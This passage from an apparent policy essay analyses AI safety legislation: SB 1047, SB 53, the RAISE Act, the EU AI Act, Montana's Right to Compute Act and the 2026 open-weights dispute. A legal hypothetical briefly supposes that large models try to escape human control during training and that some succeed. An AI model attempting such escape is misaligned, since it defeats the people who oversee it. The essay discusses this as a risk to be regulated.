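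The bill's text answers this objection, because a "full shutdown" covered only the training run and the copies that the developer controlled. Wiener (2024) explained in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that a developer who had released a model's weights would not have to be able to shut down other people's copies. He had told investors on 1 July, a month before Li's article appeared, that a recent amendment made this clear.

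The duty of reasonable care was a more serious problem for open developers. Li objected that no developer can predict every use of a model. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) traced the bill's faults to its failure to distinguish releasing a model's weights from deploying the model as a service. The final text still put the same duty on both, although a company that releases the weights has to rely on safeguards inside the model, which others can often remove with a little fine-tuning. If a model without those safeguards could give real help with a biological weapon, its developer might have had no lawful way to release the weights.

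Wiener's description of SB 1047 as light-touch and supportive of open source understates this effect. The restriction is still easier to defend than a ban on open weights, because it covered only the most expensive models and the most serious harms, and it judged developers by what a careful developer would have done at the time of release.

SB 1047 also placed the burden on companies such as Meta, which train very large models and give them away. A student or small company that downloaded one had no obligations under the bill unless they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning it. The danger to them was indirect, because Meta might have released fewer models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned in a remark quoted by The Nation (2024) that Meta would be fine but start-ups would "just die" without open models to build on. Whether that would have happened depends on how many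 models Meta would have held back, which nobody knows.

### Large companies and their smaller rivals

Regulation can protect the companies it targets from rivals that cannot afford lawyers. Lofgren and Eshoo feared that SB 1047 would entrench the large AI companies, and that these companies might influence the regulator. Ng, in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, made the same point about the Frontier Model Division, whose five-member board could have changed the threshold for fine-tuning and charged developers fees.

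The legislature replaced that division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve the agency's regulations. One seat was for the open-source community, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. That reduced the risk of regulatory capture but didn't remove it, because the industry also had a seat.

Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the bill's thresholds would soon cover start-ups, since the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. It pointed out that the 1990s export controls on supercomputers would apply to today's smartphones. This is a good argument against a fixed threshold for computing power, but SB 1047 also had a cost threshold. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, a model of that size would no longer be covered. The firm also noted that many start-ups had raised more than $100 million,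 but the bill would have applied only if a start-up spent that much on computing power for a single model.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is some evidence against the claim that it would have protected them from competition. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a company can oppose a rule that would hurt its rivals even more.

### Whether research would have left California

OpenAI predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs" to leave the state, and it wanted federal rules instead. Wiener called this a "tired argument" and said the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision (PYMNTS, *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). More than two years later, Congress is still considering bills to regulate frontier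 AI.

Wiener's reply was less certain than it sounded. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the draft did not require a developer to have any connection with California, and the final bill's definition of a developer did not mention the state either. Courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, so a judge would have had to decide how far this one reached. Lofgren and Eshoo added that Californians could still download a dangerous open model released in another state.

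Andreessen Horowitz argued that companies do react to regulation, citing announcements by Apple and Meta that they would withhold AI models from users in the European Union. But withholding products from a market is different from moving laboratories out of it. California has had a frontier AI law in force since January 2026 without any evident exodus of companies, though that law is much less strict than SB 1047.

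### The governor's reasons

Newsom (2024) wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might have to act alone. His main objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated models based on their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

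Newsom's point about small models was partly right. The genetic model that scientists used to design viruses in 2025 took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of a model nearly as good as the best American ones had cost less than $6 million. But a law that covers only some dangerous models can still be useful, and Newsom's objection is a better reason to add the others than to cover none.

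The complaint about basic functions is weaker. How a hospital or bank uses a model matters a great deal for discrimination and privacy, but it has little bearing on whether the same model can help a stranger plan an attack, because the model has that ability in every setting.

### The state laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of AI experts, and Senator Scott Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, based on their recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to Wiener's office, New York built on SB 53 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois then passed SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors.

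The table compares the three laws with the vetoed bill. The details for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Who has the main duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Never | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Take reasonable care, publish a protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire auditors, hold back a model that is unreasonably dangerous |
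| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
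| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

These laws mainly require disclosure. A company can still train a model of any size, study any method and publish what it finds without a licence. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer has to say how it manages catastrophic risk and must not mislead the public about it, but the state does not decide whether the plan is good enough.

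Anthropic had pointed out in 2024 that if the law requires only transparency, a company can publish a very weak plan and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It therefore wanted stronger incentives as well, such as liability for catastrophes. The Illinois audits add some incentive, because an outsider will check the company's conduct.

In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the legislators behind the three laws later urged companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. Such a pact would limit capabilities research itself, which none of their laws does.

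### Research and open source under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore train and study a model without meeting the act's requirements, and so can a company until it offers the model to customers.

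The exemption is narrower than it looks for a company that intends to sell its model. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and it sets no minimum training cost. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which may be before training ends. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. Much of that work has to start during development, because a training run is hard to document afterward.

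The act also exempts open-source developers from preparing the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and business customers, provided they publish the weights and information about the model under a free licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends once the model poses systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open models have the same duties as developers of closed ones.

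The EU's rule on modified models is nearly the same as SB 1047's. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. SB 1047 set its fine-tuning limit at 30% of its training threshold. Both rules leave hobbyists and most small companies free to adapt downloaded models.

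### What compliance costs

In late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He started with METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous behaviour, and put their yearly budgets at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work, because it pays higher salaries. He expected training GPT-6, OpenAI's next major model, to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most about a thousandth of that.

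People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He guessed that the next round of laws might add another 1%. If the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, a 2% loss would leave it with 9.8 times as much.

Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that a company cannot separate compliance from the rest of its work. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but Krishnan thought the department slowed the business by far more than that, because other employees have to wait for it and work around it. Ambitious young researchers might also avoid a company with more paperwork.

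Alexander answered that he had already counted this friction when he multiplied his figure by ten. Krishnan accepted 1% to 2% as a reasonable estimate of the extra cost, but said in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that friction differs from a tax because it limits how fast an organisation can move.

Neither measured any delay. Alexander's multiplier comes from informal conversations, and Krishnan offered no figure for how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down. Which of them is right probably depends on how often the law interrupts the work. A company that has to test a model once before release can run the tests while it prepares the product, but a laboratory that needed approval for each of hundreds of experiments could slow down badly, even if the direct cost were small. SB 53 is much closer to the first case, so Alexander's estimate seems reasonable for laws of that kind, but it is little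 help in judging a permit system for research. The leading companies also did most of this testing voluntarily before any law required it, so the laws add less than the full 1%.

Alexander's figures are less reassuring for smaller developers. Testing that costs $25 million is 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run, but 25% of a $100 million run, the smallest that SB 1047 covered. A small developer could probably spend less, since METR's whole budget was $5 million, but even that would be 5% of a $100 million run. Lofgren and Eshoo's concern was therefore reasonable for companies just above the threshold. The newer laws reduce the problem by reserving their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which $25 million is less than 5% of annual revenue.

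There is better evidence on the effects of other kinds of regulation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, and the number of new apps fell by about half. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors a week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became more concentrated, although most of this effect had faded by the end of the year.

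These studies support the fear of over-regulation, but the privacy law applied to almost every business that handled personal data, while the state laws put their main duties on a handful of rich companies. A law on how people use AI is a closer parallel to the privacy law. Alexander's example was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which, as passed, required schools, hospitals and employers to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year and to let people appeal against decisions. Such duties fall on thousands of organisations that have no AI specialists. Regulating applications, as Ng prefers, could therefore cost small companies more than SB 1047 would have.

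Regulatory thresholds can also discourage innovation. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examined French labour rules that become much stricter at 50 employees. Companies just below that size were less likely to innovate, apparently because growth would bring them under the rules. The study estimated that this lowered innovation across the economy by about 5%. An AI developer close to 10^26 operations has a similar reason to stop just short. People who want AI to advance as fast as possible would see that as a loss, while those who fear the largest training runs would see it as a benefit.

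## Montana's Right to Compute Act

In April 2025, while Wiener was still working on a replacement for SB 1047, Montana passed a law that makes the government justify any restriction on computing, whereas SB 1047 would have made developers answer for the dangers of their models. The Montana law was the first state law to declare a right to own and use computers, and its supporters have since tried to pass similar laws elsewhere.

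### What the law protects

In the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the Montana Legislature found that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. Legislators acknowledged in the preamble that technology industry leaders had warned of high risks to public health and safety from some powerful uses of computing, but they still chose to make restrictions difficult.

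The right covers "computational resources", meaning any tool, system or infrastructure that helps people compute or handle information. The listed examples include hardware, software, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning. The right therefore covers both a pocket calculator and a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, and it gives a researcher's training program the same protection as the machine that runs it.

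The law covers state and local laws, policies, tests and permits that restrict how owners normally use their computing resources. Legislators removed "fee" from an earlier draft of this list, so a charge on large data centres might not count as a restriction.

Any restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) identifies this as strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The interest must be "of the highest order in protecting the public", and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The law gives four examples of such interests, but courts can accept others. The four are requiring risk policies for infrastructure run by AI, stopping fraud, protecting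 people from harmful deepfakes that are spread knowingly, and preventing nuisances from data centres.

Courts normally uphold an economic regulation if they can think of any rational purpose for it. *The Right to Compute*, an essay defending Montana's law, compares them to a vice president reviewing a boss's order that sales staff write all their letters by hand. The boss gave no good reason for the order, but the vice president invents some and lets it stand. The essay argues that legislators should produce evidence instead.

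Like any state law, Montana's act cannot override federal law. A federal licensing requirement for large training runs would apply in Montana too.

### The shutdown duty that legislators removed

The law also puts one duty on organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure, such as power plants and water systems. They must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, but they can write it after the AI is running. A plan prepared under federal rules is enough. The duty applies only if the AI makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", a term the law does not define. The law sets no penalty for ignoring the duty.

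The first draft of the act, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), set a much stricter duty. It would have required operators to have a shutdown mechanism that could return the infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time, and to review their risks every year. Legislators removed both requirements before they passed the bill. Western MT News' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act* still reported them as part of the law, and the Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market think tank, repeated this when it urged Michigan to pass a similar law.

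The mistake may have spread from a campaign press release, which Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025) reproduced. The release also misquoted the test for restrictions, limiting the government to interests in "public health or safety", words that were also in the draft. The final law therefore requires less of infrastructure operators than the campaign claimed, but gives governments more possible grounds for restricting computing.

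### The campaign and the bills in other states

Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, introduced the bill. In 2023 he had sponsored a law protecting cryptocurrency miners, who run computers to earn digital currency. Pluribus News traced the right-to-compute movement to that industry's campaigns and to earlier efforts to secure access to cryptography. Barkley and Chinault, of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, credit the law's passage to Tanner Avery and the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana. The volunteer campaign RightToCompute.ai also promoted the bill, with technical help from an AI start-up in Dubai and a group of AI and blockchain companies. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) lists the act among the bills the group has supported.

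The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that drafts bills for state legislators, then turned Montana's law into a template. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* copies the findings, the main definitions and the test almost word for word, but leaves out the duty for critical infrastructure. A state that adopted it could still impose such a duty later, because the template still lists infrastructure risk policies among the compelling interests.

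Bills in other states have had less success. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind state agencies and local governments but expressly exempts the legislature. A House committee approved an amended version in June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by August, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*. In South Carolina, a close copy of Montana's law went to a House committee in January 2026, and LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) shows no later progress.

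New Hampshire's House passed a right-to-compute bill by voice vote in March 2026, even though 96 of the 108 public submissions opposed it, by the count in Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026). The Senate sent the bill for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). Legislators had also proposed adding the right to the state constitution. A House committee opposed that amendment 17 to 0, and the House killed it in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute* (2025).

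### Testing a cap on training runs

Suppose an agency in a state with Montana's law forbids any training run above 10^26 operations, the figure used in SB 1047. A developer with its own data centre in the state wants to train a model above that limit, and sues.

The cap limits what the developer can do with its own chips, so it appears to fall under the law. The agency might argue that a run above the cap has no "lawful purpose" because the cap forbids it. A court would probably reject that argument, since it would exempt every ban from the test. The agency could also argue that the law covers only restrictions that infringe property or speech rights, and that training a secret model expresses nothing. But the developer could still rely on its property rights.

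The agency would then have to show a compelling interest. Preventing mass deaths surely qualifies, even though catastrophe is not among the law's four examples.

Suppose first that the evidence of danger is strong: independent laboratories have repeatedly found that models above this size try to escape human control during training, that some succeed on test networks, and that no known safeguard reliably stops them. The agency can then show that the danger is real and that milder rules would fail. Testing a finished model before release would be too late, and a right to sue would help little if the damage far exceeded what the company could pay.

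The cap could still fail because it covers any training run. It would forbid a very large weather model that had never shown such behaviour, so a court might require a cap limited to general-purpose models. The agency would also have to explain what the cap achieves if the developer can train the same model in a neighbouring state. Its case would be much stronger if neighbouring states had similar caps.

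Suppose the evidence is contested. Some respected researchers put the chance of such a run killing a million people at 5%, others put it near zero, and no experiment settles the question. The possible harm is just as severe, so the interest is still compelling. The outcome then depends on what the agency must prove. If it must show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, it loses even on the 5% estimate. But it has a case if it only needs to show a serious risk, because a 5% chance of a million deaths amounts to 50,000 expected deaths.

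Montana's law does not specify how likely a harm must be, but the word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the government. The agency would therefore have to persuade the judge that the pessimists are right, and explain why it had not first tried milder rules, such as safety tests during training or tighter security around the data centre. The contested cap would probably fail, even if the judge thought the pessimists might be right.

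### Whether a statute can bind the legislature

The developer would have a much weaker case if the legislature, rather than an agency, imposed the cap. Montana's law nominally binds the legislature because it covers state actions, including "any law". But the legislature can repeal an ordinary statute or make an exception to it, and courts generally follow the newer and more specific law. Legislators could also declare in a new law that their cap was necessary and narrowly tailored.

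A constitutional right, unlike a statute, would bind later legislatures. Montana's legislators found that their constitution already contains a right to compute, but the state's courts decide what the constitution means. New Hampshire's failed constitutional amendment would have avoided this uncertainty.

Supporters can reply that a statute still gives people some protection. In *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the "Right to Compute"* (2026), the Reason Foundation argued that the state's bill would give innovators a way to challenge burdensome rules. That is a good answer for rules made by agencies, counties and cities, because those bodies cannot repeal a state law. Barkley and Chinault also hope that an explicit right will guide future legislators, but this depends on whether those legislators agree with it. As a reader of Western MT News pointed out, the governor who signed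 Montana's law had signed a ban on TikTok two years earlier.

### Who benefits

Because the law mainly restrains agencies and local governments, some critics think it will mostly help companies build data centres that residents don't want. Gizmodo reported warnings that such laws could mainly benefit large players. One commenter in *Montana passes Right to Compute act* (bilsbie, 2026), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, objected that nobody was stopping individuals from running a server. Avery himself said the bill would make Montana a "world-class destination for AI and Data Center investment", as quoted in the Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act*.

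Barkley and Chinault reply that the right also covers phones, laptops and home servers. They fear that limiting the largest companies' computing power would make it easier to limit everyone else's, until a university or independent researcher needed approval to train an advanced model. The Mackinac Center adds that states can deal with data-centre zoning separately.

The law's wording makes that separation difficult, because its definition of computational resources includes infrastructure. A county could probably still act against a noisy data centre, because the law lists nuisances among its compelling interests. It would have more trouble defending a ban meant to keep electricity prices down or preserve farmland.

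Ohio's bill could produce many such disputes. Henry (2026) reported in *Lame duck data center legislation?* that the state had more than 100 active moratoriums on data centres in September, and that all 18 communities voting on the issue in November chose to curb or ban them. The right might one day protect a hobbyist, but data-centre companies have more to gain from it now because governments are already restricting their projects.

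Other commenters on Hacker News had hoped for a right to install any software they like on their own phones. Montana's law does not give them one, because it restrains only governments, so Apple and Google can still lock the devices they sell. Most American constitutional rights have the same limit, but the RightToCompute.ai campaign had promised freedom from "corporate monopolies" as well. The law could even make a right to install software harder to win. If the state ordered manufacturers to open their devices to other companies' software, a manufacturer could argue that the order restricted its own computing resources and had to pass the same test.

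### Acting before the danger is proven

The demanding legal test also makes it difficult to act early to prevent a catastrophe. In a VKTR article quoted on Hacker News in February 2026, a commentator named Wilcox predicted legal challenges to safety testing before release, bias audits and even transparency rules. This seems right for compulsory safety tests, because the law expressly covers tests and permits. The law might not cover a duty to publish a safety plan, since that duty does not stop anyone from using a computer.

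ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* defends the high bar because it keeps governments focused on "tangible, evidence-based threats" and on illegal conduct instead of the technology. This works well for fraud, because prosecutors can charge the first people who use a new AI tool to cheat customers, and legislators can use those cases to justify a narrow rule. But if the first clear case of harm is a catastrophe, the evidence comes too late to prevent it.

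A government could gather evidence earlier from laboratory tests and reports of near misses. AI developers hold most of that information, and recent laws in California and New York require the largest developers to report critical incidents. The Abundance Institute's *AI* (2025), a presentation to Montana legislators, listed both laws among the policies not to follow. A state that took this advice and adopted Montana's test would have to prove a danger before restricting AI, but would give up one of the main ways to find out whether it is real.

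## The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

Montana's test would require a government to prove a danger before restricting AI. OpenAI acted without such proof in February 2019, when it withheld its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Defenders of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, still cite that decision as a false alarm. In July 2026, a Chinese company's plan to give away a far stronger model brought the argument to the White House.

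### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and learned to predict the next word from the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could often write a page or so of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller model but held back the full model, the training code and the data. The announcement's signatories included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

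OpenAI admitted that it was unsure whether the decision was right, and it acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It mainly hoped to gain time for discussion. It wrote that the methods behind GPT-2 were so fundamental that nobody could control research on them without slowing AI as a whole.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had chosen the better GPT-2 samples. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

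In April 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* said that fears about GPT-2, and about GPT-4 in 2023, "came and went". The GPT-2 example shows that a developer can misjudge its own model. It is weaker evidence that the fears were baseless, because criminals and propagandists now use much better models to write the kind of text OpenAI described.

The essay also conceded that hacking is a more tangible danger than earlier ones. It responded to Anthropic's decision to offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the model produced 181 working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system) in a test on the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. In 2019, OpenAI could describe only possible misuse, whereas Anthropic could point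 to flaws its model had already found in widely used software.

### Kimi K3 and the reported ban

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 2,000 times as many as GPT-2. Moonshot promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages in tests by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Kimi also ranked above Anthropic's previous flagship on text and cost 40% less.

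Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that parts of the administration again wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped both plans, but some of them had since left. Other sources expected the government to use purchasing rules and public pressure instead of an outright ban.

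Tom's Hardware pointed out that a ban would have been hard to enforce, because anyone can download published weights and run them privately. A ban could have restricted large American companies, which have lawyers and auditors, but would have had little effect on a criminal abroad.

Officials also objected to Kimi over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable model this way. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration still supported open-weight models and ordinary distillation but was threatening sanctions over theft. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported that Moonshot denied the accusation and credited changes to the model's architecture.

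### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, Andreessen Horowitz and 19 other companies and organisations published Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They compared the choice over open weights to the early days of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argued that open weights let universities and small businesses build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier.

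The signatories' argument about safety was more contentious. They acknowledged that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that outsiders can find faults in an open model that they would never see in a closed one. They also argued that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which resembles the standard of proof in Montana's law.

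By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter. OpenAI signed, although Axios had reported in July that it and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Forlini (2026) doubted that the signatories were acting on principle alone (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and companies that build products on other people's models want cheap ones. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models and would gain if its open competitors disappeared.

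Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company statement on 27 July, the day Moonshot released Kimi's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the strongest AI and use it for conquest or repression. He considered it irrelevant whether such a model had open weights, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for an army.

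Amodei was also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that do not behave as their developers intend. He thought open-weight models might pose more of these risks than closed ones, because developers can hardly monitor how people use the weights and can never withdraw them. But he thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

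*The New York Times* reported, according to The Decoder's summary, that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security to push for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That report is compatible with Amodei's denial, because limits on chips and distillation would hold back Chinese companies without banning their models.

### Whether compulsory testing would amount to a ban

Some critics thought compulsory testing would have much the same effect as a ban. In August, Scott Alexander observed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that Anthropic had endorsed only open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open models to be capable of dangerous hacking within a year. He thought the statement left readers to draw the obvious conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, had accused Amodei of using fear to win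 rules that only Anthropic could easily meet and that would eliminate start-ups and open-source models.

SB 1047 had raised the same problem for the most expensive models. A company with a closed model can satisfy a regulator by filtering requests and checking who its customers are, but if retraining removes every safeguard in an open model, the company can't release it under the same standard.

Amodei answered that testing should settle whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. He mentioned new training methods that might make open models safer. He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

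Chinese developers have since tried one such approach, leaving a dangerous ability out of the model instead of guarding it. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models. Xiaojian Li, who founded an AI safety company, told them that removing such material from training works fairly well but cannot eliminate the risk. This approach is also likely to be harder for hacking than for biology, because a model that is excellent at finding and fixing software faults already has much of what an attacker needs, whereas most users don't need detailed knowledge of how to grow viruses.

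The critics are therefore right that compulsory tests could stop the release of the strongest open models, and that the tests would catch more models each year if the danger threshold stayed fixed. But weaker models could still be released, and a developer could pass by finding a safeguard that works. How close the rule came to a ban would depend on the pass mark, which Amodei did not specify, and on whether China took part, because a Chinese company can publish weights without US approval. Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective.

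### From the August framework to the November chip rule

The White House's August 2026 framework lets companies submit closed models for voluntary review instead of requiring tests, and it does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that this could help Chinese open-source companies. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

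China then moved towards its own restrictions. In October its commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. "World-leading" language models might also face limits on use abroad. Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, released its newest flagship model without the weights. The supply of strong Chinese open models could therefore shrink even if the United States never bans them.

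The American government restricted access to chips instead. Chinese companies cannot freely import the best Nvidia processors, but they could rent time on them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, and chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In guidance on 1 December, the government told some operators already serving such customers to get permission by 17 February 2027 if they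 want to continue.

The early effects seem substantial. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the time between the company's major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship might then arrive around mid-2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Both forecasts come from people with an interest in how the rule is seen. Moonshot is also trying to rent more capacity in Europe.

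The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also supported a bill to give it authority over such sales. A data-centre operator could argue that the department has claimed a power it previously asked Congress to grant.

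The rule leaves Americans free to download and run any model already published, so Reason went too far in describing it as part of a campaign by foreign-policy hawks and safety activists against people's freedom to run open models on their own computers. The rule does restrict open-ended capabilities research, because it limits who can train large models, whether or not they plan to release the weights. These limits depend on where a company is based, so they would not reduce the danger from an equally capable model trained in California.

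### How to measure the risk that a release adds

Both sides accept that criminals can misuse open models. They disagree about marginal risk, which is how much difference a particular release makes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a method for judging this. An analyst first specifies the threat, then asks how serious it already is without the model and how well existing defences work. The analyst then estimates how much the model adds to the threat and how easily defenders could respond to that increase, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

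The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 people with little skill try to break into company networks each year, and 20 succeed using search engines and AI models already available to them. If a new open model would raise that to 30, its marginal risk is 10 break-ins. Now suppose defenders use the same model to find and repair flaws, stopping a fifth of the attacks that would have succeeded. The total falls to 24, so the release adds four break-ins a year. At $5 million each, those four cost $20 million, which an official could compare with what the model saves its legitimate users.

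The result also depends on timing. If another company would have released an equally good open model six months later, this release adds only half a year of harm, or two break-ins. Developers often rely on this argument, and it is sound for one company deciding alone. It is less convincing when every company uses it, because each can say that another would soon have released a similar model. Small increases also compound. If five releases in a row each raise successful attacks by 15%, the total roughly doubles, although no single release looks alarming.

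The method gives a less reassuring answer for rare disasters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to make a pandemic virus, and that a model raises each group's chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000. If an attack would kill 10 million people, releasing the model adds 900 expected deaths a year, even though there would almost certainly be no successful attack in any given year. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so two careful analysts could produce estimates that differ a hundredfold, and the decision would depend on which analyst the government believed.

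### What tests of open models have found

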